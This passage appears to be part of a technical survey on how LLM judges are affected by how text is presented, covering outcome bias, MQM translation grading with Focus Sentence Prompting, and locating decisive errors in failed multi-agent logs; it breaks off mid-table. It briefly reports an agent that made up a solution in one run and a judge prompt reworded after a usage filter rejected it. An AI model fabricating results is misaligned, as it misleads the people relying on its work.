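In these tests, the judge was given earlier verdicts that it had not reached itself. Its own verdict, with its reasons attached, could influence it more or less strongly. In medicine, *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports in its title another problem with evidence that arrives over time, although assessing a patient also differs from grading another system's output.

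### Grading a decision by its result

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

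Students rated the successful version 0.70 higher on average across seven such pairs. They rated it higher in 44% of comparisons, lower in 9% and the same in 46%. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the experiment may have understated the effect. Asked by Baron and Hershey whether outcomes should count, participants thought they should not. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

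An outcome can be legitimate evidence when an evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, because a bad result is then some reason to suspect a bad decision. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by telling the students the probabilities that the physician had. A judge with an agent's full transcript is in a similar position. It can see the files and messages the agent had at each step, so it has less need to infer the quality of a decision from its result.

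In the charity's transcript, the February stand-in at step 4 was reasonable and openly recorded. A judge that has already read the false sentence in step 8 may blame step 4, even though the same step would look careful if the report had disclosed the substitution.

A judge can also ignore errors in the reasoning and look only at whether the final result is correct, a bias that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists as "fallacy oversight".

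Hindsight bias, which is different from outcome bias, is the tendency to think, once we know what happened, that it was likely all along. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested recent models for hindsight bias by asking them to estimate the probability of an outcome in 90 everyday situations, either in advance or after being told that it had occurred.

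GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower probabilities when Jhang told them to set the outcome aside than they did in advance, the opposite of human hindsight bias. Without that instruction, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher and Gemini's, at its high setting, were 0.9 points higher. Such instructions also work on people to some extent. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that participants lowered their estimates when they had to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

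This is encouraging for judges, but it doesn't rule out outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's students knew the probabilities and still rated decisions lower when they turned out badly. A model could estimate the 8% risk perfectly and still be biased by the outcome.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compared the decisions clinical AI systems made with only the patient record up to that moment and with the complete record. The complete record barely changed the endpoint they reached, but they did 33 points worse on the measure of errors along the way and 9 points worse on the safety measure. These systems were making decisions, not grading them, but the evaluation method is useful for judges too. A separate pass, given the later evidence, checks for invented facts and for decisions that rely on results not yet available, but doesn't score clinical quality.

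### Which arrangement has which risk

A judge sees the outcome before it assesses any step if it is given the whole context at once or begins its search with the final report. Whether this is a problem depends on the question. The judge has to know the outcome to say which error caused a failure, but not to say whether a decision was reasonable when the agent made it. For a report or a translation, the ending is part of the work under evaluation, so the judge should normally take it into account. Even then, having read the later text can make the judge miss a flaw, such as a term that appears long before its definition.

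Early commitment is mainly a risk when the text is revealed cumulatively and the judge can still see its earlier verdicts. Narrowing the text by halves increases the risk, because the judge's first choice removes half of the text. If the reading ends at the first reported error, the judge is fully committed, because it reads nothing further that could change its verdict. Judging segments in isolation largely avoids both early commitment and the influence of knowing the outcome, because the judge never sees its earlier verdicts and sees the ending only when it reaches the last segment.

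Allowing revision should help with early commitment. In the belief-adjustment example, one reader ends at 0.32 and the other at 0.68, and both could return to 0.5 if they weighed the two passages together afterwards. But being allowed to revise may not be enough while the old answer is still visible. GPT-4o did not fully recover when it received the whole task again, and the judges in the test by Kapetanovic and colleagues failed to make many corrections after seeing a wrong label.

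A more promising procedure is to collect verdicts during the reading, then ask for a final verdict in a new request that contains the complete output and none of the earlier scores. For the charity's transcript, the judge might first rate step 4 acceptable provided that the report discloses the February figure. In the final request, it would see that the report omits the figure and place the fault in step 8. If the judge instead reversed its verdict on step 4 and could cite only the bad ending, outcome bias would be a likely explanation. At the token counts given in the first section, the final request adds 8,000 input tokens to the 36,000 that cumulative reveal uses.

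## Translation grading: the same text judged whole and sentence by sentence

Translation is a good subject for testing how the presentation of a text affects a judge's verdict, because professional annotators have already marked individual errors in thousands of machine translations, and an evaluator can split a translation into pieces of any size. In a study at Amazon, Domhan and Zhu kept the translations fixed and varied how much of them the judge received in each request.

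### Marking errors with MQM

The judges used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that human annotators also use. The annotator marks each faulty passage, called an error span, and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Fixed weights then turn the marks into a score. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses weights of 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a punctuation error, so a translation with two major errors and three minor ones has 13 penalty points.

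An MQM judge should find about the same errors whether it reads a document whole or one sentence at a time. Context can legitimately change some verdicts, since a pronoun that looks fine in a single sentence may turn out to refer to the wrong person. But the errors marked sentence by sentence are still in the whole document, so there is no reason for the total to fall sharply.

### Longer inputs, fewer marked errors

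The translations came from the 2024 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, and went from English into German, English into Spanish and Japanese into Chinese. Domhan and Zhu used three input sizes. Segments of one or a few sentences averaged 103 tokens, counting both source and translation, and complete documents averaged 507. For the third size, they joined documents in random groups of five, and each group averaged 2,713 tokens.

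The six judge models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The ordinary prompt, adapted from the earlier GEMBA-MQM prompt, is a request for all the errors in the input, usually with three short worked examples.

The judges marked fewer errors as the input grew. For two of them, we can estimate the number of errors marked per document by multiplying the running time by the number of spans marked per second, then dividing by the 13,423 documents. The table also shows ranking accuracy, the share of pairs of translation systems that the judge ranks in the same order as the human annotators. In each cell, the first figure is for single documents and the second is for groups of five.

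| Judge and prompt | Errors marked per document (estimate) | Ranking accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary prompt | 4.7 → 1.7 | 72.1% → 72.6% | 29 → 13 min |
| Qwen2.5-32B, one sentence at a time | 8.9 → 8.6 | 80.6% → 82.3% | 58 → 58 min |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary prompt | 5.5 → 2.7 | 82.0% → 72.6% | 63 → 46 min |
| DeepSeek-V3, one sentence at a time | 11.0 → 10.6 | 85.0% → 86.6% | 151 → 156 min |

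With the ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5-32B marked 64% fewer errors when given the same documents in groups of five, and DeepSeek-V3 marked 50% fewer. DeepSeek-V3's ranking accuracy also fell by more than nine points, and accuracy fell with length for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o too. Qwen2.5-32B ranked the systems about as well as before, though its accuracy was lower to begin with.

A judge can miss many errors and still rank systems correctly. If it misses two thirds of the errors in every system's translations, the order stays the same, but the judge is much less useful for finding which sentences to fix.

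Domhan and Zhu suspect that the judges tend not to write long answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists averaged about 300 tokens when it graded whole documents, but totaled about 1,000 per document when it graded the same text in segments. In a large collection of chatbot conversations, 99% of replies were shorter than 516 tokens, so a complete error list would be unusually long for a chatbot reply.

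### Longer examples and overall scores

Short worked examples might teach the judge to give short answers, so Domhan and Zhu replaced them with five examples roughly as long as the text under evaluation. The judges marked only slightly more errors, and their ranking accuracy still fell substantially on longer texts.

Asking for an overall quality score as well as a list of errors didn't solve the problem either. The score was still sensitive to length and ranked long translations no better than the weighted error count. It worked well with the sentence-by-sentence method, probably because the judge could then base it on a more complete list of errors.

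### Focus Sentence Prompting

The most successful prompt showed the judge the complete source and translation but asked it to grade only one sentence. The evaluator repeated the request for every sentence and added up the errors. Domhan and Zhu call this Focus Sentence Prompting (FSP).

The table compares FSP with the other two arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the judge sees | What it has to grade |
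|---|---|---|
| Separate segments | One segment and its source | That segment |
| Whole document, ordinary prompt | The full source and translation | Everything |
| FSP | The full source and translation | One sentence |

The last two arrangements show the judge the same text and differ only in the question asked. On the groups of five documents, FSP raised the number of marked errors about fivefold for Qwen2.5-32B and fourfold for DeepSeek-V3. Surrounding each document with four unrelated ones lowered the count by only about 4%. At these lengths, then, the judges missed errors because they had to report on all the text in one answer, not because they had a lot of text in view.

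We can't tell from this whether the narrow question directs the judge's attention or gives it more room to answer, because FSP does both. A single request that required a separate entry for every sentence would help distinguish the two explanations.

FSP also avoids early commitment, since each request is independent and contains the whole document. The judge finds the source passage for each translated sentence itself, so the evaluator doesn't have to match them, which is difficult when a translator has merged or split sentences. With FSP, GPT-4o ranked 86.5% of system pairs correctly on the original segments, close to the 86.9% of the best metric in the 2024 competition.

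The main drawback of FSP is that it sends more text and takes longer. A group of five documents contains about 25 segments, so FSP sends roughly 68,000 tokens of text where the ordinary prompt sends 2,713. Running time rises much less, because most of it goes into generating output, and because the document comes at the start of every request, so the computer can reuse its earlier processing. On single documents, FSP took twice as long as the ordinary prompt with Qwen2.5-32B and 2.4 times as long with DeepSeek-V3. On groups of five, it took 4.5 and 3.4 times as long, respectively. Much of the extra time goes into describing extra errors, and the time per marked error is only slightly higher.

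Some of those extra errors may be false alarms, since a judge asked for the errors in a sentence may report one even if there are none. The ranking accuracy is some evidence against this, as is the finding that FSP's marks on long documents overlapped more with those of human annotators. But with every prompt, most of the text that the judges marked was text that people had left unmarked. Without error-free versions of the faulty translations, we don't know how often FSP would mark an error in a correct sentence.

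### Fine-tuning

Domhan and Zhu also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 43,307 examples of human error marking from the previous year's competition, covering all three input sizes. The fine-tuned judge marked a more consistent number of errors across sizes and kept its ranking accuracy high. Only English to German appeared in both the training and the test, but the training also helped with the other two language pairs.

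The fine-tuned judge marked fewer errors on segments and single documents than the prompted judges, probably because the human annotations it was trained on contain fewer marks. A judge can therefore produce good rankings without marking many errors. Comparing one judge's counts at different lengths makes more sense than comparing counts between judges.

Domhan and Zhu recommend fine-tuning where possible and FSP for models used as they are. One reason they prefer fine-tuning is that FSP can't penalise the omission of a whole sentence, because no request covers a sentence the translator skipped. An evaluator could also go through the source sentences and check whether the translation covers each one, but they didn't test this.

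### Do newer judges still need the narrow question?

The judges in this study are now old, and its longest inputs are short compared with the reports in LongJudgeBench. FSP is still in use, however. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main judge of literary translations and checks its results against human annotations of more than a million translated words. The two were broadly consistent in showing that revising a translation improves fluency and style more than accuracy.

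Their work also includes an experiment much like the comparison between FSP and the ordinary prompt, except that models revised translations instead of grading them. Each model saw the full source and the full draft, and rewrote either one segment at a time or the whole document at once. In the first round, GPT-4o changed 17.7% of the draft when working by segment but only 1.2% when working on the whole document. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 31.8% and 1.1%. GPT-5.2 changed similar amounts either way, 27.8% and 25.8%, and its whole-document revisions improved quality slightly more, as measured by FSP.

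If this carries over to grading, strong recent models may no longer need separate questions to treat a long text thoroughly. But revising a text is a different task from finding errors in it, and the documents were only about 2,000 words long. An evaluator can easily test a judge by giving it the same text whole and in pieces and comparing how many errors it marks.

Judges also miss errors for reasons other than length. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts on individual English–Russian segments. GPT-5.4 found 24.6% of the errors that experts had marked with the GEMBA-MQM prompt, and 51.5% with better instructions and carefully chosen examples. Another expert found 46.8%. A judge using the GEMBA-MQM prompt would therefore miss some of the same errors in a short document that it misses in a long one.

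### Errors of consistency across sentences

Most translation errors are local, so the results above are weak evidence about structural flaws, such as a company whose name changes between the first page and the third. The prompts listed inconsistency among the possible errors, but Domhan and Zhu state that they did not specifically analyse consistency, coherence or references between sentences. Joining five unrelated documents lengthens the input but adds no relations between distant passages for the judge to check.

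The FSP judge's context includes both versions of the company's name. But the judge grades one sentence at a time, so each version may look acceptable in its own sentence. If the judge does detect the mismatch, it may mark both sentences or only one.

Human annotations are also a poor guide to consistency errors. Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement on an earlier set of WMT translations as F1, counting overlapping marks of the same category as a match. For mistranslations, human annotators reached 0.37 with each other, and the four models reached 0.32 to 0.37 with the humans. For "inconsistency", the humans reached 0.08 and the best model 0.05, and for inconsistent use of terms, the humans reached 0.01 and every model scored zero. With reference marks this unreliable, even a separate analysis of consistency errors could not have told us much.

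Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, avoided this problem by creating the inconsistency themselves. They took English documents that several systems had translated into Korean and built mixed versions, with each segment drawn at random from a different system's translation. Korean verbs show how formal the speaker is, and in one mixed passage the style switched from plain to formal to informal within three sentences.

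Ten professional translators saw complete documents but marked errors and gave scores segment by segment, much as a judge does under FSP. The coherent documents averaged 86.1 out of 100 and the mixed ones 86.9. Fourteen automatic metrics also failed to penalise the mixed versions. One of them, FALCON, a language model judge that works on whole documents, gave the two versions average scores only 0.04 points apart.

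The inconsistency was easy to notice for people looking for it. Three researchers compared 102 pairs of passages, choosing the one in each pair that read like the work of a single translator, and they picked the coherent passage 87.3% of the time. Comparing two passages is easier than scoring one, so what they were asked to look for may not explain the whole difference. Still, the professional translators had the full text, and their scores didn't reflect its most obvious structural flaw. Showing a judge the whole document is probably not enough either, unless the judge is also asked how the parts fit together.

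Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, built a judge that runs GPT-4.1-mini in three separate passes. One pass checks the fluency of a translated segment on its own, another checks the segment's accuracy against its source, and another checks consistency across the whole translation. In the consistency pass, the judge lists recurring names, terms and fixed expressions, notes every form in which they appear, and marks the forms that don't fit.

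Adding this pass changed 10.1% of the scores but did not change the ranking of the translation systems. The judge found few consistency errors, had trouble keeping track of recurring items in long texts and often couldn't locate an error. It also mistook ordinary grammatical endings for inconsistencies so often that FACET discards the mildest errors the judge reports. A stronger model might do better. Human annotations for the test were not yet available, so we don't know how many of the changed scores were improvements.

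Another option is to find the related passages before asking the judge about them. *TermJudge* (2026) first determines a reference translation for each term and flags every departure from it. The judge then decides whether the wording of each departure is wrong in itself and whether it is consistent with the document's other translations of the same concept. The judge doesn't have to keep track of the terms itself, which FACET did poorly. This works only when an evaluator can list in advance what to compare, as with terminology.

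## Agent failure logs: Who&When and TraceElephant

How the judge receives the text should matter more for logs of failed agent runs than for translations. A reader can recognise most translation errors on the spot, but a step in an agent run may be fatal only because of what happened later. Zhang and colleagues (2025) and Chen and colleagues (2026; not the team behind LongJudgeBench) tested this directly with their collections of failed runs, Who&When and TraceElephant. Each team had the same model read the same logs whole, step by step and by halves. Their results differ on which arrangement is best for finding the step that went wrong.

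### The decisive step and the responsible agent

Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs in which several agents took turns. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team for the task, and these logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an Orchestrator directs specialists such as WebSurfer and FileSurfer, and these logs have up to 130 steps.

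The target is the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. Zhang and colleagues call the step containing this error the decisive error step, and the agent that acted at that step the responsible agent. In the hypothetical correction, the earlier steps stay the same and the later steps follow from the corrected one.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs. They read the logs and, where necessary, visited the websites the agents had used. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and the three discussed these until they agreed. Their guideline was to choose the agent that had made the most serious mistake and then a step by that agent. The most serious mistake isn't always the earliest decisive one, so some labels may not match the definition, and a judge can lose points for a defensible answer.

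### Three ways to read a log

| Method | What the judge receives | What it has to answer | When the verdict becomes final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | The whole log | Which agent made the mistake, at which step, and why | After one answer |
| Step-by-step | Everything up to the latest step | Whether the latest action contains an error that could hinder the task, and why | At the first yes |
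| Binary search | A segment, at first the whole log | Which half contains the most critical mistake | At each choice, which discards half of the segment |

All-at-once is whole-context presentation, and step-by-step is cumulative reveal with a stop at the first flaw. The prompts also differ in other ways that could affect the scores. An all-at-once judge has to count the steps, starting from zero, while in step-by-step the program keeps track of the step. The step-by-step prompt includes an instruction not to be overly critical. The binary search prompt forbids explanations, and explanations help. When Zhang and colleagues removed the request for reasons from the other two prompts, all-at-once became 7.4 points worse at naming the agent on short logs, and step-by-step became 4.4 points worse at naming the step.

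Binary search also assumes a single error. *EDGE* (2026) adapted these methods to runs with several errors but left out binary search, because the judge would have to track several segments at once and the method would lose its efficiency.

Each method ran with and without the "ground truth". *ReCast* (2026), which reuses the prompts, clarifies that this means the correct answer to the agents' task, not the label the judge is meant to predict.

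### Results with GPT-4o

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first figure in each pair is for when the judge was given the correct answer to the task, and the second is for when it was not.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All-at-once | 54.3 / 51.1 | 55.2 / 53.4 | 12.5 / 13.5 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
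| Step-by-step | 35.2 / 26.0 | 34.5 / 32.8 | 25.5 / 15.3 | 7.0 / 8.8 |
| Binary search | 44.1 / 30.1 | 51.7 / 36.2 | 24.0 / 16.6 | 6.9 / 6.9 |

All-at-once was clearly the best at naming the agent. Step-by-step was the best at naming the step in three of the four settings, and binary search was the best in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues explain that a judge needs a broad view to compare the agents, but has trouble picking out one step in a long text. Another, simpler reason for step-by-step's poor agent scores is that it names whichever agent acted at the step where it stopped, so one false alarm can make both the agent and the step wrong.

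The differences on long logs rest on very few cases. When the judge isn't given the correct answer, step-by-step names the right step in five of 57 logs (8.8%) and all-at-once in two (3.5%). When it is given the answer, step-by-step leads by one log. In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran the three methods with GPT-4o. Without the correct answer, step-by-step named the right step in 7.5% of long logs (standard deviation 2.6) and all-at-once in 2.9% (2.0). On short logs, the figures were 14.0% (1.2) and 11.9% (1.6). Step-by-step also led in the rerun when the judge had the answer, so the order held up even though the gaps are small.

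Zhang and colleagues' random baseline for short logs, 19.1%, looks too high, which casts doubt on their conclusion that all-at-once judging identifies the step less often than random guessing. Sun, Li and colleagues, in *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, give the average length of these logs as 8.7 steps. With that average, if every log has between 5 and 10 steps, a judge that picks any step with equal probability can be right at most about 12.6% of the time, which is about the same as the all-at-once score. The published 19.1% must come from some other way of guessing.

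*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes comparing every method with three rules that, like random guessing, ignore the content of a log: always naming the first step, the middle step or the last. A method gets credit only for how much it beats the best of these. This is a sensible check on a judge that stops early, which could score well simply because the errors in a collection tend to come early.

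### Close guesses and exact ones

An engineer looking for a fault may only need to know roughly where it is. On long logs, accuracy in per cent changes as follows when a guess may be a few steps off:

| Method | Exact | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 | Within 4 | Within 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 4.4 | 12.1 | 19.8 | 30.2 | 37.1 | 43.1 |
| Step-by-step | 7.9 | 14.7 | 16.4 | 18.1 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
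| Binary search | 6.9 | 13.8 | 19.0 | 22.4 | 31.9 | 36.2 |

All-at-once overtakes step-by-step once guesses up to two steps off count as correct. Each further step of tolerance adds 6 to 10 points to the all-at-once score, so the judge's guesses are spread almost evenly around the labelled step. They are often close to it, but show no particular tendency to match it exactly.

Miscounting steps could be part of the reason. *DeFA* (2026) ran all-at-once on all of Who&When in three configurations. The method named the exact step in 15% to 18% of logs but came within one step in 46% to 47%. Chance explains some of this difference, because a random guess on a nine-step log is within one step about a third of the time. Still, numbering the steps in the prompt is easy, and any fair comparison of the arrangements should do it.

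Judges may also find the faulty step more often when they are asked for less. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) used 311 agent runs with planted errors, and its judges read each run whole. When asked only for the step, GPT-4.1 was right in 58.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. When also asked for the agent, the type of error and a reason, as in the benchmark's own prompt, they scored 50.8% and 51.4%.

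All three methods got worse as the logs got longer, and the step-by-step method declined most steeply. Zhang and colleagues sorted the long logs into five groups, from 5–17 steps to 93–130. In the group with the longest logs, every method found almost none of the decisive steps.

Early reasoning models also identified the error step more often when they read these logs step by step than all at once. OpenAI's o1 was right in 13.8% of cases step by step and 10.3% all at once, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.9% and 3.5%. Only o1 did better than GPT-4o, and its prompt was slightly different because OpenAI's usage filter had rejected the original.

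The results are more useful when aggregated across logs. All three methods correctly identified WebSurfer as the agent responsible for the most failures in Magentic-One, so a developer can use the judges to decide which agent to improve first, even though they are wrong about most individual logs.

### The cost of stopping at the first flaw

Suppose a judge that reads step by step raises a false alarm at a sound step with probability f, independently at each step. To reach an error at step t, it has to get past t − 1 sound steps without a false alarm. The probability of this is

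(1 − f)^(t − 1)

With f = 5% and t = 20, even a judge that never misses a real error would find this one only about 38% of the time (0.95^19), because in the other cases it would already have stopped.

| False-alarm rate per step | Reaches step 5 | Reaches step 20 | Reaches step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 83% | 61% |
| 5% | 81% | 38% | 8% |
| 10% | 66% | 14% | 0.6% |

A false-alarm rate that would be excellent for a judge giving one verdict per log is therefore poor for a judge giving fifty. Real false alarms aren't independent, which reduces the problem somewhat. If the judge raises no false alarms in half of the logs and has a 10% rate per step in the other half, the average rate is still 5%, but the judge reaches step 20 without a false alarm in 57% of logs.

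Figures from Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o does stop early. Reading step by step, it wrote 1,626 tokens per short log and 1,516 per long log. It gave at most 8.7 answers on the average short log, so unless its answers were much shorter on long logs, it gave at most about eight on the average long log before stopping. Long logs average 50 steps.

A judge that stops too early may still have found a real flaw. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Magentic-One run in which the agents had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, WebSurfer returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators, and at step 9 the Orchestrator passed them on without checking. At step 12, the Assistant made up a solution. According to Wang and colleagues, correcting step 8 or 9 would not have been enough to rescue the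 run, so step 12 is the decisive error. A judge that stopped at step 8 would therefore have named the wrong step.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce wrong stops with a hybrid method. The judge first reads the whole log and names the responsible agent. It then reads step by step, but looks for the mistake only among that agent's actions. On long logs, this raised step accuracy from 7.9% for step-by-step reading alone to 12.3%. But the judge can't find the mistake if it has named the wrong agent, and it named the right one only 57% of the time.

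The hybrid used 149,177 tokens per log, more than all-at-once and step-by-step combined (104,826). This is probably because it no longer stops at the other agents' mistakes and so reads further.

### Reading past the first flag

Sun and colleagues removed the rule that stops the judge at its first yes. Their judge reads step by step until it has flagged five steps, or three on short logs. It then receives the whole log with the list of flagged steps and gives a final verdict.

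When GPT-4o was not given the correct answer to the task, it named the decisive step in 25.9% of long logs, compared with 8.8% under the stop rule. A list of three flags contained the decisive step in 20.4% of logs, and a list of five in 35.2%. In many logs, the judge flagged the decisive step only after flagging others, and the stop rule can miss these cases.

Some of the improvement does not depend on careful reading. When Sun and colleagues flagged random steps instead, GPT-4o still scored 14.8% on long logs. On short logs, it scored 31.8% with random flags and 32.5% with real ones. A random flag doesn't indicate where the error is, but it shows the judge an agent's name next to a step number, which may help it count steps.

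For GPT-4o, Sun and colleagues took the older methods' scores from the original Who&When results, so differences in set-up could also have contributed. They ran DeepSeek-V3 themselves under every method, and it scored 7.4% with the stop rule, 16.7% with random flags and 25.9% with real ones. Real flags barely helped DeepSeek-R1, which scored 9.3%, 11.1% and 13.0% under the same three conditions. They also chose the number of flags that worked best on the test logs, which makes all the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new logs.

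A second version of their method drops the incremental reading and asks the judge whether any agent acted outside its role and whether any agent repeated a command. The answers provide the flags for the final verdict. With this version, GPT-4o scored 27.8% on long logs and used 24,657 tokens per log, compared with 111,310 for the incremental version. As with Focus Sentence Prompting in translation, narrower questions helped a judge that still had the whole input.

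In one of their examples, the agents had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon, and WebSurfer extracted incomplete data from the PDF at step 4. An all-at-once judge blamed step 22, where the Orchestrator issued a warning. The question about repeated commands flagged steps 3 and 6, where the Orchestrator gave the same instruction, along with WebSurfer's replies. With these flags, the judge correctly chose step 4.

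Two such questions suit a team with fixed roles and a tendency to get stuck in loops. For other systems, an evaluator would need different questions and would have to know the typical failures in advance.

### The cost of rereading

For a log of n equal steps, a judge under cumulative reveal reads n(n + 1)/2 steps in total, which is (n + 1)/2 times as many as under all-at-once presentation. For a log of 50 steps, that is 25.5 times as many.

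The measured difference is smaller because the judge seldom read to the end. On long logs, Zhang and colleagues counted 87,720 tokens for step-by-step and 17,106 for all-at-once, a ratio of 5.1. Reading all of a typical long log cumulatively would take roughly 436,000 tokens. The stop rule saves most of those tokens, but only because the judge gives its verdict without seeing most of the log.

Binary search used 34,659 tokens, almost exactly twice as many as all-at-once, as expected when each request is half as long as the one before. Zhu and colleagues measured waiting times per long log of 3.9 seconds for all-at-once, 6.9 for binary search and 35.5 for step-by-step.

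### TraceElephant

The Who&When logs record each agent's outputs but not its inputs. If an agent gives a wrong figure, a judge can't tell whether the agent misread a correct document or received a wrong one from another agent. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, developers couldn't reliably assign blame from the outputs alone.

They therefore recorded 380 new runs, including the full input at every step, the tools' responses and a description of the system. The 220 failed runs form the benchmark. They come from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software bugs. Three annotators labelled them, and their first independent labels agreed fairly well. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does, was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps.

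GPT-4o was again the main judge. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the judge was given the correct answer to the task or, for SWE-Agent, the test results.

| Runs | All-at-once | Step-by-step | Binary search | Searching judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step, Captain-Agent (85 runs) | 29.4 | 22.4 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Step, Magentic-One (91) | 25.2 | 20.9 | 13.2 | 30.8 |
| Step, SWE-Agent (44) | 29.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 | 29.6 |
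| Step, mean of the three systems | 28.1 | 16.7 | 12.9 | 30.3 |
| Agent, mean of the three systems | 62.2 | 60.9 | 38.9 | 65.9 |

All-at-once is now more accurate than step-by-step at identifying the step, and step-by-step is almost as accurate as all-at-once at identifying the agent. The methods ranked in the same order on step accuracy without access to the correct answer, with all-at-once at 22.7%, step-by-step at 12.5% and binary search at 9.1%.

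The searching judge can list the outputs of all the steps, open the full input and output of any one step, and submit an answer. It beat all-at-once by only 2.2 points. Chen and colleagues gained another 3 points by letting the judge rerun part of the task. For up to three suspicious steps, this version replays the run, changes the input so that the agent avoids the suspected mistake, and checks whether the next three steps improve. The replay gives the judge evidence that it could not get from the log, however the log was presented.

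### Why the order reversed

Chen and colleagues suggest that step-by-step did worse because their logs are longer, so its later requests exceed what the model can handle. But the last and longest step-by-step request contains the same log as the single all-at-once request. If GPT-4o can't handle that much text, all-at-once should suffer on every log, and step-by-step only on those where it reaches that length.

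Differences in run length don't explain the reversal well either. Captain-Agent's runs average 20.5 model calls in TraceElephant, against 9.6 in Who&When, but Magentic-One's runs are about the same length in both (29.3 and 28.8), and all-at-once still overtook step-by-step there. The recorded inputs add a lot of text to each step, so TraceElephant's logs could be much longer in tokens, but this again affects both methods.

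Longer logs could also hurt the step-by-step method by creating more chances for a false alarm. That harm would come from the stop rule rather than the amount of text.

The recorded inputs are a more convincing explanation. Without them, the all-at-once score on steps fell from 28% to 18%. Removing the system descriptions as well lowered it to 16%, about what step-by-step scored with everything included. Chen and colleagues report this comparison only for all-at-once and the searching judge. They say the other methods followed a similar trend, but without the figures we can't tell whether removing the inputs would restore the old ranking.

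TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. The decisive step can therefore be a failed check rather than the mistake it should have caught. A judge that stops at the original mistake will then be wrong, even though it read the log correctly. The step-by-step judge also now had to decide whether a step was the origin of the failure, not just whether it contained a harmful error. It can hardly decide that before it knows what the later agents did.

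The choice of model can't explain the reversal, because both teams used GPT-4o for their main results. But the average exaggerates the reversal because it weights each system equally, and SWE-Agent, which has no counterpart in Who&When, accounts for most of the gap. Step-by-step found the decisive step in 3 of SWE-Agent's 44 runs, and all-at-once found it in 13. On the two systems the benchmarks share, the gaps are six runs out of 85 and four out of 91.

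A later test of GPT-4o on both benchmarks, in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), didn't fully reproduce the reversal. On TraceElephant's Captain-Agent runs, all-at-once scored 16.3% and step-by-step 14.0%, a difference well within the variation between repetitions. On the Magentic-One runs, step-by-step scored 13.0% and all-at-once 5.8%. Both all-at-once scores are much lower than the ones Chen and colleagues reported, and are close to what they found without inputs or system descriptions, so the judges in the later test may have received less information about each run.

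### Early errors and late ones

Chen and colleagues also divided the decisive steps into three equal groups by their order in the run. For Magentic-One, the judge found 8% of the early steps, 19% of the middle ones and 52% of the late ones. These figures appear to come from the searching judge, their default for such analyses. On the other two systems, accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

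They attribute the difference to Magentic-One's long cycles of exploring and replanning. Dividing the task badly at the start may cause no visible trouble for many steps, while a late error tends to leave a direct trace, such as a failed command or a mismatch with a web page.

In this kind of early error, the plan looks acceptable until the judge compares it with what followed. A judge reading step by step can detect the error when it occurs only by predicting its consequences. But even the searching judge, which had access to the whole log, still missed 92% of the early errors.

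When judges that see the whole run make a mistake, they tend to blame a step that comes too late, as in the fish bag example. *Auditing Failure Attribution* tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 on complete runs. GPT-4.1 named a step after the planted error in 87 of its 128 wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 105 of 133. The consequences of the error may have been easier to detect than the error itself.

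### Results with newer models

In the DCFA experiments, the most complete comparison with newer models, Wang and colleagues ran all three methods on Who&When with six models. The table gives step accuracy in per cent for the two best-known models and the average of all six.

| Judge | Short logs: all-at-once / step-by-step / binary search | Long logs: all-at-once / step-by-step / binary search |
|---|---|---|
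| GPT-5 | 15.9 / 27.8 / 31.7 | 3.4 / 13.8 / 10.3 |
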